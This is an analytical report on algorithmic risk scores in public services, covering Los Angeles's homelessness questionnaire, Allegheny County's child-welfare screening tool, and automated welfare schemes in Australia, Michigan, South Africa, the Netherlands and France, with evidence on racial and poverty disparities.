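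These events are only a proxy for vulnerability. A stay in jail partly reflects where police patrol and whom they arrest. If police arrest Black homeless people more readily than white ones, a score that predicts jail will rate Black people as more vulnerable and so, in this setting, move them closer to housing. Some of the apparent bias in the old questionnaire will then be a result of policing. This objection applies much less to deaths, but CESTTRR combined them with the other events in one measure.

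### Did lower scores mean fewer homes?

Scores affected people's chances of being housed. Fewer than 9 percent of adults who scored 11 were listed as matched to permanent housing but not yet living in it, compared with more than 33 percent of those who scored 17. LAHSA told The Markup that the questionnaire could favour some racial groups, but that researchers had found no such effect in housing placements.

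These statements can both be true, because a difference of 6 percentage points in the share of people who score in the top band may lead to only a small difference in housing. In The Markup's data, 32 percent of white adults and 26 percent of Black adults are high scorers. If 20 percent of high scorers and 5 percent of everyone else got a home, 9.8 percent of white adults and 8.9 percent of Black adults would be housed. Other parts of the process could easily hide or reverse a gap of that size. Case managers could argue for particular clients at meetings, some landlords rejected people with an eviction on record, and some people turned down the homes they were offered.

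The Markup could not check LAHSA's claim. The agency's file listed only each person's latest status, so someone who had been housed and later returned to the street would not appear as housed. The file also left out the case managers' arguments and the supply of housing.

In June 2026, according to LAHSA, federal money was housing, sheltering or otherwise serving 7,545 households in the region, most of them in permanent supportive housing. Of those households, 37 percent were Black and 31 percent white. Black people made up 30 percent of the homeless population in the 2022 count. There is no sign in these figures that Black people were shut out of supportive housing. But the comparison is rough, because the figures come from different years, cover families as well as single adults, and include people who may have moved in long before. They also can't be used to tell whether Black people received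 as much housing as their needs warranted.

Nobody appears to have compared who got housing before and after coordinated entry in the way that Wu and Meyer compared counties in Indiana. That would be difficult now because the agencies had no common list before 2013, so there is no good record of the people they passed over. The VI-SPDAT gave Black people lower scores, and people with higher scores were more likely to get housing. But we cannot say that the questionnaire amplified the disparity without knowing whether Black people did better or worse under the old queues and lotteries.

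### What replaced the questionnaire

OrgCode announced in December 2020 that it was time to phase out the VI-SPDAT. OrgCode's *The Time Seems Right* said the firm would no longer promote or defend the questionnaire, but advised cities to keep using it for a year or two while they developed something better. A later statement said this was because cities used the questionnaire however they liked, few had adopted the improved third version, and arguments about it had become a distraction from housing people.

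OrgCode admitted that it had not designed the VI-SPDAT with racial or gender equity in mind. It said it had tried to include race as a factor, but advisers warned each time that this would break fair housing law. It also blamed cities for treating the score as a decision, when the "DA" in the name stood for "decision assistance". That complaint is fair, but OrgCode had also let anyone download the questionnaire without training, which it later called "potentially a mistake".

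In Los Angeles, the CESTTRR researchers found a way to reduce the racial gap without scoring people by race. They reweighted the existing questions and cut them from 35 to 19. One measure of accuracy rose by 11 percent. Their measure of bias fell from 5.9 to 0.7 percent for Black clients and from 3.2 to 0.2 percent for Latino clients. These results come from past answers to the old wording. The researchers also reworded most of the questions, but their trial of the new version, with 49 clients and 18 case managers, tested whether people found it acceptable, not whether it predicted harm.

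They also warned that a fair ranking would not guarantee that people would be housed fairly. A score can show who is in danger, but not what kind of help would work. Some people with high scores do well with temporary rent support, and some with low scores need permanent housing.

LAHSA reduced the role of the score before it replaced the questionnaire. The Los Angeles Coordinated Entry System's *CES Permanent Supportive Housing Prioritization and Matching Guidance* (2023) normally required an adult to have 8 points to be considered for supportive housing, though staff could also put someone forward at a case meeting. Among those who qualified, people who had been homeless, or enrolled in a programme, the longest had priority. Applicants also had to have identification and proof of their social security number on file, except in limited circumstances. Such papers are hard to keep while living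 outdoors, and similar administrative burdens caused people in Indiana to lose their benefits.

The guidance also brought back a kind of queue. For a new building with 50 flats, staff would invite 100 eligible people to apply, and the managers would process applications in the order they arrived. A person who took longer to complete the forms could therefore lose a home to someone less ill, an outcome coordinated entry was supposed to prevent.

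By April 2026 the county was training staff to use the Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool. According to Los Angeles County Homeless Services and Housing's *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training* (2026), this 19-item questionnaire replaces the VI-SPDAT for adults and assesses their risk of adverse events. The Markup had found the largest racial gap among young people, for whom the CESTTRR researchers had recommended developing a separate tool.

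It is too early to say whether the gaps have narrowed in practice. The Markup's data end in October 2022, and the predicted improvement still has to be checked against the scores and placements of people assessed with the LA HAT. The researchers urged officials to do so regularly.

The county will now be responsible for the data needed to do so. In June 2026 HUD suspended federal funding to LAHSA and the regional homelessness body, and on 26 October the regional body voted to move coordinated entry and the homelessness database from LAHSA to the county, as MyNewsLA's *LA Region Homeless Entity Awards LA County as Data Lead* (2026) reports.

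Los Angeles also wants more control over the homes it pays for. Newsroom America's *LA to Take Control of Who Gets Housed in City-Funded Units* (2026), which summarises an announcement from the mayor's office, reports that 91 percent of the units in the city assigned to homeless people are offered to households from anywhere in the county. A tentative agreement would let the city place people in housing itself, and the mayor has complained that current policies give no priority to city residents. If the city gives them priority, placement could depend on where someone has been sleeping as well as how vulnerable they are.

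## Does Allegheny County's child-welfare score treat poor and Black families unfairly?

Critics of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool think it scores poor and Black families too high. A high score makes it more likely that an investigator will visit a family, and some of those visits end with a judge sending a child to foster care. Critics of the Los Angeles questionnaire had the opposite concern, that it scored Black people too low, because a high score there could help someone get a home.

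Child protection had large racial gaps long before the county adopted the tool in August 2016. Nationally, Black children are 88 percent more likely than white children to be investigated for maltreatment, and more than twice as likely to enter foster care. About 13.5 percent of Allegheny County's residents are Black, but roughly half of the reports to its child-protection office involve a Black child. The tool could therefore be biased and still be less biased than the process it replaced.

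### From a hotline call to a score

State officials first sort the reports from teachers, doctors, relatives, neighbours and others. The county must investigate any report that alleges abuse under Pennsylvania's legal definition, whatever the score. The remaining reports mostly allege neglect, and include cases of truancy and parental drug use. These remaining reports made up 79 percent of the total in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019). County employees called screeners decide which of them to investigate.

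Screeners could already look up everyone named in a report in the county's data warehouse, which links records from child welfare, the courts, the jail and other services, but they had little guidance on how to use what they found, and nobody could check whether they had looked. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) says that screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and dismissed a quarter of the highest-risk ones. The tool supplied those risk ratings, so the comparison relies on its scores being right.

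Now the screener reads the allegation, reviews the family's records and runs the tool. For each child in the home, the model estimates the probability that a court will order the child's removal within two years if the county investigates. It uses records on the children, parents, other household members and alleged perpetrators, but it does not use race. The software converts each probability into a score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the highest score in the household.

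If that score is 18 or more and there is a child under 16, the screen shows a "high-risk protocol" instead of a number. The county then investigates by default, and a supervisor must approve any decision to dismiss the report. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least 7, the default is to dismiss the report. For other reports, the screener sees the number and decides without a default. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score.

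The scores rank families and are not percentages. Grimon and Mills (2026) explain in *Better Together* that in a similar tool in Colorado, a score of 1 meant a chance of removal below 0.5 percent, a score of 15 meant 14 percent, and a score of 20 meant 48 percent. Even at the top score, slightly more than half of the children would not be removed.

### What the score predicts

The original tool contained two models, one predicting a child's removal from home and the other predicting another call to the hotline. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that the screener saw whichever score was higher. The second model was a poor measure of danger, since a hostile neighbour or former partner can report a family repeatedly. The county dropped it in November 2018 and later explained that a high score for repeat calls could reflect things other than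 serious abuse and neglect. The county thus conceded an important part of the argument Eubanks had published earlier in 2018.

Removal is a better target but still a proxy, so a model that predicts it can still reproduce prejudice in past decisions, as Eubanks objected. The economist Katherine Rittenhouse has studied the effects of the county's tool with Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, who built it. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (2026), they acknowledge that removal decisions can contain errors and biases.

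Hospital records offer a check from outside the child-protection system. In the Colorado study, children with higher scores later had more hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment, across racial, gender and income groups. The scores therefore contained information about harm in every group, but they could still have been too high for one of them.

### "Parenting while poor"

Eubanks argued that the tool has data only on families who use public services, and so counts "parenting while poor" as poor parenting. Suppose two mothers are treated for equally serious depression, one at a clinic paid for by the county and the other through private insurance. If a neighbour later reports both of them for leaving a child alone, only the first mother's treatment can raise her score, because the county has no record of the second mother's.

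The county has removed the most direct measures of poverty from its score. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), the first version used records of benefits such as SNAP and TANF, and the second did not. The second version still used records from the jail, juvenile probation and behavioural-health services, which cover mental illness and addiction. These records can also act as proxies for poverty, so the change addressed only part of Eubanks's objection.

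The county also points out that screeners could see the same kinds of records before the tool existed. If the score were scrapped, screeners would still have those records, and any bias in how they interpreted them would remain. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to return to the old system, but it does not help the mother at the public clinic, because screeners can see more about her than about her neighbour under either system.

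Rittenhouse and her co-authors also write that poverty is strongly associated with maltreatment, and that recent research suggests the link is causal. If so, poor children may get higher scores because they are in more danger. But an investigation may be the wrong response to danger caused by a lack of money. In discussion groups summarised by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, parents, lawyers and social workers said that the money spent on such models would be better given to families. The department replied that many of the groups' concerns did not appear justified, and that participants had not been shown the evidence on racial gaps.

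### What the tool would do alone

In 2022 a group led by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University asked what would have happened if the county had simply followed the scores. After they wrote their paper, the county told them their data contained errors and sent a corrected set. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats every calculation with the corrected data. The table gives the corrected percentages of children whom the county investigated, or would have investigated by following the scores, among those for whom screeners had a choice.

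| | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Screeners using the tool, 2016–2018 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The last row assumes that the county would investigate every child the model labelled high risk. That would have meant investigating 58 percent of all the children, considerably more than the screeners did, which explains some of the difference. But the tool also marked a narrower group for mandatory investigation, and that group included 32.5 percent of Black children and 20.8 percent of white children, still a large gap of 11.7 points.

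Before the correction, the paper had found the tool alone more accurate than the screeners, by 51.0 to 46.5 percent. In the corrected data, the screeners were slightly ahead, by 50.4 to 48.4 percent, and the researchers withdrew any conclusion about which was more accurate. The racial gap hardly changed, so that finding is much safer to rely on than the one about accuracy.

Rittenhouse and colleagues rightly call the comparison purely theoretical, because the county never intended the tool to work without people. But the comparison still shows what would happen if screeners began to defer to the score. It can't show whether the higher scores were unfair. In Rittenhouse's data, reports about Black children were also more likely to end in removal than reports about white children in the same band of scores, so the scores did not overstate Black children's chance of removal. Neither study can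 show whether the removals themselves were fair.

### When the scores were wrong

In the tool's first year or so, a software fault caused some database searches to return zeros, and screeners saw the wrong score for some families. To find out whether screeners caught these mistakes, De-Arteaga and her co-authors later compared the scores displayed with the correct ones, using 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

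The screeners often noticed that something was wrong. They chose to investigate almost 60 percent of families whose displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, compared with around 30 percent of other families with a displayed score in that range. The screeners could still hear the allegation and look up the correct records, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed.

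Screeners were worse at overriding scores that were too high. They sent 57 percent of the reports wrongly marked for mandatory investigation to an investigator, only slightly less than the 66 percent for all reports with that mark. These errors are more worrying for families because they can lead to unnecessary investigations.

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced screeners followed the score more closely than those who had worked without it. As those more experienced screeners leave, the county could lose some of the judgement that protected families from the software fault. The study found no evidence that the effect of experience differed by the child's race.

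De-Arteaga and colleagues also tested whether screeners were more likely to follow the tool when a family was poor, and found no sign that they were. Among reports that should have been marked for mandatory investigation, screeners investigated similar shares in poor and better-off neighbourhoods. But the test covers only what screeners did after the model gave its score, so it cannot detect whether poor families were more likely to get a high one.

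### Did the racial gap shrink?

Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 79,725 reports, mostly of neglect, that screeners handled between 2010 and September 2019. Before the county introduced the tool, reports involving a Black child were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports involving only white children. Afterward, the gap fell by 3.3 points, or 31 percent. Among reports with the same score and similar allegations, the gap was 6.4 points before the tool and fell by 3.1 points afterward.

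The tool gives Black children higher scores, but it could still narrow the racial gap in investigations because screeners had treated families with equally high scores differently. Among the highest-scoring reports, they had been about 9 percentage points more likely to investigate when a child was Black. The high-risk protocol made investigation the default for all such families, and the gap in this group fell by 6 points.

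This seems to have happened largely because the county investigated more high-risk white families. One sign is the share of reports that screeners dismissed but that were followed by a child's removal from home within six months. It fell from 1.5 to 1.2 percent for white families, a proportionally larger decline than the one from 3.0 to 2.7 percent for Black families. If investigations protect children, these declines are good for both groups. However, Eubanks's main concern was surveillance of the poor, and a racial gap can close without the county investigating fewer poor families.

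By one measure, fewer investigations turned out to be unnecessary. The share of reports that led to an investigation but no confirmed allegation fell from 24.8 to 20.2 percent for Black families and from 21.7 to 17.8 percent for white families. Over the same period, that share rose among abuse reports, which the tool could not affect. But among the highest-scoring neglect reports, more investigations than before ended without a removal. Some of those families may have received useful help, while others may have gone through a frightening visit for no benefit.

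The study also examined how often children were removed from their homes, using abuse reports as a comparison group because the county had to investigate them both before and after the score was introduced. The racial gap in removals within three months barely changed among abuse reports. Among neglect reports, it fell by 1.7 percentage points more, about 48 percent of the earlier gap, but this estimate was statistically significant only at the lenient 10 percent level.

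The size of these effects is uncertain. The overall gap in investigations fell sharply when the tool was introduced and then partly rebounded, though the improvement among the highest-scoring families lasted. De-Arteaga and colleagues, looking at a shorter period, found that the tool did not significantly reduce or increase disparities. The corrected Carnegie Mellon figures show a fall of only 0.7 points. The county's 2024 summary, relying on an earlier draft by Rittenhouse and her co-authors, reported that the gap among the highest-risk families had fallen by 83 percent, but the published figure is 65 percent.

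Two of the three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, also have a stake in the result. They disclose that they still work with the county on other projects and have interests in a data analytics company. The county commissioned an evaluation from outside researchers, which also found smaller racial differences after the tool was introduced. But the county's summary of it, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2023), attributes the change to the tool together with "surrounding policy and practice changes". These studies make it unlikely that the tool widened the racial gap in investigations, but it is less certain how much of the narrowing the tool caused.

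### A randomised trial in Colorado

A trial in Larimer County, Colorado, separated the effect of a risk-scoring tool from that of other changes happening at the same time. Between November 2020 and March 2022, Grimon and Mills randomly divided families into two groups. The teams deciding whether to investigate could see a risk score for only one of the groups. The trial covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Families stayed in the same group if they were reported again.

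The researchers then searched statewide hospital records. Children in the group with scores had 21 percent fewer hospital visits for injuries, about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance about 7 percent of the time. The group also did better on a broader index that combined injuries with five other kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment, and that result was somewhat less likely to occur by chance. The number of investigations did not rise, so the teams seem to have made better choices about which families to investigate.

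The teams did not do this by following the score, since high-scoring families were no more likely to be investigated with the tool than without it. The score summarised a family's history but not the current allegation, and notes from the meetings suggest that it let the teams focus more on what had changed in the home. Grimon and Mills found no significant change in repeat reports or removals, but the trial was too small to detect even fairly large effects on removals.

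The results on race are striking but uncertain. Without the tool, Black children with below-average scores were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores. With the tool, the two rates were about the same. But only 170 of the children, 3.6 percent of the sample, were Black, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 Black children. A gap estimated from so few cases can easily be much too large. Across all scores, the investigation rate for Black children fell by 13 percentage points, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance.

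Differences in hospital visits between richer and poorer children, and between racial and ethnic groups, also appeared to shrink by half or more. None of these reductions was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper had reported a highly significant result for the groups combined. The researchers traced that result to a problem with a command in their statistical software.

One of the trial's less noticed findings suggests that Eubanks was right to suspect the score of burdening poor families more, even though the people using it seem to have corrected for this. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the score had made the decisions by itself. They concluded that the teams had protected low-income and Hispanic children from disproportionate investigation under the algorithm. This was a simulation, because a real test would have been illegal.

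The authors registered their plans in advance and worked at universities in Sweden and Indiana. But Vaithianathan and her colleagues built the tool, supplied the scores and the random assignments, and lead the wider research programme with Putnam-Hornstein. The setting also differed from Pittsburgh's, because Larimer's teams of about five people discussed each report together and no default favoured an investigation.

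### What caseworkers say about the scores

A second Colorado county, Douglas, let researchers record its meetings. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts covering 207 reports, some of which went to teams with access to a score. None of the researchers had helped to develop the tool. The teams with access discussed each report before looking at the score.

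When the score agreed with their decision, caseworkers took it as confirmation and moved on. They found scores in the middle of the range useless, and one called a 12 "a very neutral number". When a high or low score contradicted them, they usually discounted it, saying that it gave too much weight to a family's past or missed facts such as a new step-parent or help the family was already getting. In one case they dismissed a report with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the old concerns.

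The caseworkers therefore made much the same criticism as Eubanks, that a long record with the agency can produce a high score whether or not a child is in danger now. Their scepticism limited both the harm and the good the score could do. The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a score, and both times a high score led the team to seek a closer look at the family.

The recordings are limited evidence, because they date from soon after the tool's introduction and the caseworkers knew that researchers would study them. More importantly, Douglas County had no equivalent of Allegheny's high-risk protocol, under which screeners need a supervisor's approval to dismiss a report that scores 18. In interviews summarised by the Allegheny department, some screeners said they felt pressure to follow the tool. They did not know how it weighed the data, and some reran it with slightly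 altered information to find out.

### Disability and the Justice Department

The tool also uses behavioural-health records, which raises a separate question about disability. In 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit organisation of statisticians, published an audit criticising this use. Among other things, they objected to inputs that record whether someone has ever had contact with a county system, because a parent who recovered years ago can never remove that fact from the calculation. The studies of race do not address this problem, and a tool that treated Black and white families alike could still penalise parents for having sought treatment.

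The Associated Press (2023) reported in January that several people had filed civil rights complaints about the tool in autumn 2022. Two sources said lawyers in the US Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had urged them to do so. The Associated Press also reported that the department was investigating whether the county's use of the algorithm discriminated against people with disabilities or other protected groups. A county spokesman said officials were not aware of any complaints, according to Popular Science's *The DOJ is investigating an AI tool that could be hurting families*.

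Neither the department nor the county appears to have announced a result, so the outcome is unknown, and the lack of an announcement is not evidence for either side.

The county still uses the tool. The Department of Human Services' public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it in the present tense and says the department has advised other places considering similar models. Of those places, Oregon stopped using its own algorithm and California abandoned plans for one, both partly over fears about racial bias.

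### Race and poverty need separate answers

*Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024), the widest comparison so far, studied more than a million maltreatment investigations in 121 counties across eight states. After counties adopted risk models, investigators confirmed maltreatment less often among Black and Hispanic children, but more often among children from poorer families. The models did not make investigators less likely to confirm maltreatment again later. The tools varied, and their effects differed between counties, so the results cannot be applied directly to Allegheny County.

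The evidence does not support the claim that Allegheny's tool made racial disparities worse. The score rates Black children as riskier on average, and if the county's screeners had always followed it, the racial gap in investigations would probably be wider than it is now. But they did not always follow it, and the gap stayed about the same or narrowed. Most of the evidence for a narrowing comes from people with ties to the tool or from evaluations the county paid for, but independent researchers also found no widening.

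Eubanks's argument about poverty has held up better. The county has dropped benefit records and the prediction of repeat calls, but its data still contain far more about people who depend on public services than about those who can pay for private ones. The increase Eiermann found among poorer children could mean that investigators recognised more real maltreatment, or that they judged poor parents more harshly. To tell which is true in Allegheny County, researchers would have to compare poor and better-off children in equal danger, using evidence such as hospital records instead of the agency's decisions. No published study of the tool appears to have made this comparison.

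## Have automated welfare systems elsewhere harmed the same groups?

Other governments have also automated parts of their welfare systems, usually to find people they had overpaid. Some used a fixed rule, such as a formula for estimating income, and others used a risk score. When a rule is wrong, a claimant can often prove the mistake with old payslips. A score is harder to challenge because it can be right on average and still lead inspectors to visit single mothers far more often than married couples, a pattern that can only be detected in the records of thousands of people.

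### Robodebt in Australia

Australians on unemployment or student benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and the payment falls as earnings rise. At that time, the tax office knew only what each employer had paid over the year. When the two records disagreed, welfare staff used to investigate, often by asking the employer for payslips. In 2016 the government automated most of this work nationwide, in a scheme Australians called Robodebt. The software sent the claimant a notice asking her to explain the difference. If she couldn't produce payslips, which might be several years old, it divided her annual earnings equally between the fortnights and treated the result as her actual earnings for each one.

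Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the financial year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, goes on unemployment benefit for the second half and truthfully reports that she is earning nothing. Her tax record shows $13,000 for the year. Spread over 26 fortnights, that comes to $500 each, including the 13 in which she had no work. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, the calculation is:

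false debt = 13 × 0.5 × ($500 − $100) = $2,600

She owes nothing, but she now has to prove it.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but goes wrong for casual workers, students with summer jobs and anyone who moves between work and benefits. These groups make up a large share of people claiming unemployment benefit. Some of those who received notices did owe money, but the averaged figure could not show which ones. Staff had handled about 20,000 such cases a year, and the automated system could send out that many notices in a week.

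Claimants were complaining publicly by the end of 2016. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled several times that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and few people heard about the rulings because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. In November 2019 the government finally conceded in the Federal Court that it had no lawful basis for a debt it had demanded from Deanna Amato, a claimant.

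In June 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement of a class action and put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected A$751 million of that from about 381,000 of them. It refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was unlawful. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

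Robodebt closely resembles Indiana's system. In both, the state made people with little money responsible for producing documents and treated a missing document as proof against them. But these totals don't show whether Aboriginal or migrant claimants fared worse than others, so they are evidence about poverty and insecure work more than about race.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan had already made much the same mistake. In October 2013 its unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS, which compared claimants' weekly reports with employers' quarterly wage records and could spread a quarter's pay evenly over 13 weeks. If the figures conflicted, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that she no longer used. If she did not reply within about ten days, the system could find her guilty of fraud without any employee looking at the case. The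 agency then demanded the money back, with interest and a penalty of four times the amount.

By the time the agency stopped these automatic findings in 2015, it had accused about 40,000 people. The state later reviewed 22,427 of the findings and reversed 93 percent. The false positive rate, meaning the share of all honest claimants who were wrongly accused, would be much lower. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

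People who lose a job can claim unemployment insurance whatever their savings, so the harm reached some people who had not been poor before. This fits Eubanks's prediction that such systems would spread beyond the poor. But a penalty of that size does the most damage to someone with no savings and no current wage.

### South Africa's relief grant

In May 2020 South Africa introduced a grant for people with no income and no other grant, now worth R370 (about US$23) a month. Regulations issued in April 2022 accepted applications only online and, in many cases, treated the automated decision as final. The system checked applicants' bank accounts and government databases. It could count any deposit as income, even a loan or money the applicant was holding for someone else, as the legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social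 grant* (2026). Rejected applicants could appeal only online, a serious obstacle for people who cannot afford a smartphone or data.

Gaffley writes that the government intended the grant for roughly 18.3 million people, but the number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. He attributes the fall to the digital process. This comparison has the same weakness as Eubanks's count of refusals in Indiana, because other things changed too. The 2022 regulations lowered the income limit, which would have removed some recipients even without the digital process.

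The legal finding is firmer. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those authorising the automated bank and database checks. It found that the online-only process affected the rights to equality and social security. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal was due to hear the case on 25 August 2026.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

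The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and checks afterwards whether parents were entitled to it. Until 2019 it applied an all-or-nothing rule. A mother who had received €10,000 but could not document €300 of her own contribution to the childcare costs might have to repay all of it. Many families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros. Officials also refused a payment plan to parents they decided had acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

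While this rule determined how much a family lost, a risk score helped determine which families came under suspicion. From 2013 the authority used a machine-learning model to score applications for the benefit, and employees examined those with the highest scores. For part of that time, the model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Low income also raised the score, since poorer parents could claim more. Officials separately used nationality when looking for organised fraud, so suspecting some people from a country could lead them to check others from it.

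Foreign parents can qualify if they live in the Netherlands lawfully, so officials could have checked each applicant's right of residence directly. Instead, they used citizenship as an indicator of the risk of a false claim. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that these uses of nationality were unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million. The regulator established that officials had used a protected trait, so the evidence of discrimination is direct rather than inferred from a gap in the results.

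The authority wrongly accused roughly 35,000 parents of fraud, and the number it recognises as victims has grown as more families have applied for compensation. The model did not select all of them. In the best-known group of cases, which began in 2014, investigators suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven and stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used it. The total therefore covers harm from the whole anti-fraud campaign and does not show how many families the score alone put at risk.

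Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of the families, spent years trying to find out why their payments had stopped. The national ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017, and two members of parliament and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws kept pressing for documents. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice". The cabinet resigned the next month, and the government promised each victim at least €30,000.

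### The French family-benefits score

CNAF, the French family-benefits fund, pays child benefits, housing aid, a minimum income and other benefits to 13.8 million households. It calculates a score for each household every month. The scores use data on more than 32 million people, according to the campaign group La Quadrature du Net in EDRi's *CNAF’s discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). CNAF introduced a new version of the scoring algorithm in January 2026 and, unusually for a welfare agency, published its code and weights.

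CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) explains how the fund built this version. Inspectors checked 12,000 randomly chosen households and found that 18 percent had an overpayment that had lasted at least six months and totaled at least €600. To predict such overpayments, the analysts then used logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each circumstance a number by which it multiplies the odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20 percent risk means odds of 1 to 4.

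The table shows some of these multipliers, from the formula for months in which the state fills in most of a claimant's income declaration automatically. A second formula, for earlier months, will go out of use in March 2027.

| Household's circumstances | Odds multiplied by | Share of such households with a large, long overpayment |
|---|---|---|
| Receives over €1,400 a month in benefits | 2.9 | 33% |
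| Receives over €250 a month in in-work benefit | 2.6 | 42% |
| Has a child over 19 at home | 2.1 | 32% |
| One partner has no job | 1.3 | 29% |
| Both partners work | 0.8 | 8% |
| Income at least twice the minimum wage | 0.4 | 4% |
| A legal guardian manages the claim | 0.3 | 6% |

These differences grow quickly when multiplied together. Suppose a family living on about the minimum wage receives €800 a month in benefits, including €300 in in-work benefit. The in-work benefit multiplies its odds of a large overpayment by 2.6 and the total multiplies them by 1.8, giving a combined multiplier of 4.68. A family with twice the minimum wage and €150 in benefits has a multiplier of 0.4. If the two are otherwise alike, the poorer family's odds are nearly 12 times as high. If the richer family had a 3 percent risk of a large overpayment, the poorer one would have a risk of about 27 percent.

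Insecurity also raises the score. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a court brief, the odds rise by a factor of 1.8 if a household's entitlement to the minimum income has changed at least twice in two years. But CNAF says that the score selects households with no income at all less often than random checks would, and that these households make fewer mistakes because they have no earnings to misreport. In Indiana, by contrast, automation cut off benefits for some of the neediest people at recertification.

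CNAF argues that low-paid families have more overpayments because their benefits depend on earnings that change from month to month and must be declared every quarter. This is more convincing than a similar argument would be in Allegheny County. The French analysts used data from randomly selected households, so the data do not reflect inspectors' past suspicions. They also keep the formula fixed for several years, which prevents a feedback loop.

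However, the choice of what to predict was not neutral, because the score searches only for overpayments, even though about a quarter of the money that CNAF's checks correct is owed to claimants. CNAF replies that after two years 60 percent of overpayments remain uncorrected, compared with 10 percent of underpayments. That explains why a fund wanting to recover money would look for overpayments, but the score gives no comparable help to claimants who are paid too little.

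### Single parents and foreigners in the French scores

CNAF left sex, nationality, address and the results of earlier checks out of the new formula. Even so, its own statisticians found in October 2025 that single parents (especially women) and households with a member from outside the European Union were over-represented among the highest 5 percent of scores. Other facts about these households evidently act as proxies for the facts that CNAF removed. La Quadrature du Net submitted the statisticians' study to the court. CNAF replied that the study was neither reliable nor significant, although it covered every claimant in 2024.

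CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025), the minutes of an ethics meeting, reports that large, prolonged overpayments occurred in 31 percent of single-parent families, compared with 18 percent of all households. Single-parent families accounted for 27 percent of all such overpayments. Together, these figures imply that they made up about 16 percent of households. Yet they made up 49 percent of the highest-scoring 1 percent under the previous version of the score, and inspectors checked almost every household in that group.

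Single parents therefore had a higher risk of overpayment, but their share of the highest scores was much larger than their share of the overpayments. This can happen even when the scores are calculated correctly, because a group with a moderately higher risk can dominate the very top of a ranking, and inspectors with time for only a few cases take them from the top. According to a prediction in the same minutes, checking 5 percent of households instead of 1 percent would reduce the single-parent share from about 50 percent to between 40 and 43 percent. Random checks would reach single parents about 16 percent of the time, so the score increases the disparity in scrutiny relative to random selection. Nobody has published a comparison with the cases CNAF's inspectors would choose on their own.

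The harm also depends on what a check involves. The score prompted only 166,000 of the 31.5 million checks that CNAF carried out in 2024, and most of the rest were automatic comparisons of data. But it prompted 46 percent of the on-site checks. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en réplique*, an earlier brief, describes inspectors who visited people's homes, read their papers, questioned neighbours and counted toothbrushes to see who lived there. CNAF says that it is looking for errors in general, and only 7 percent of the score-based checks ended in a finding of fraud. But a study that CNAF commissioned, quoted in the brief, found that inspectors tended to presume fraud when a score was high.

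### The case before the Conseil d'État

La Quadrature du Net's *Application instituting proceedings* (2024) opened a case against the score before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Fifteen organisations brought the case in October 2024, and ten more had joined by January 2026. They argue that the score discriminates and breaks a European rule against purely automated decisions that seriously affect people.

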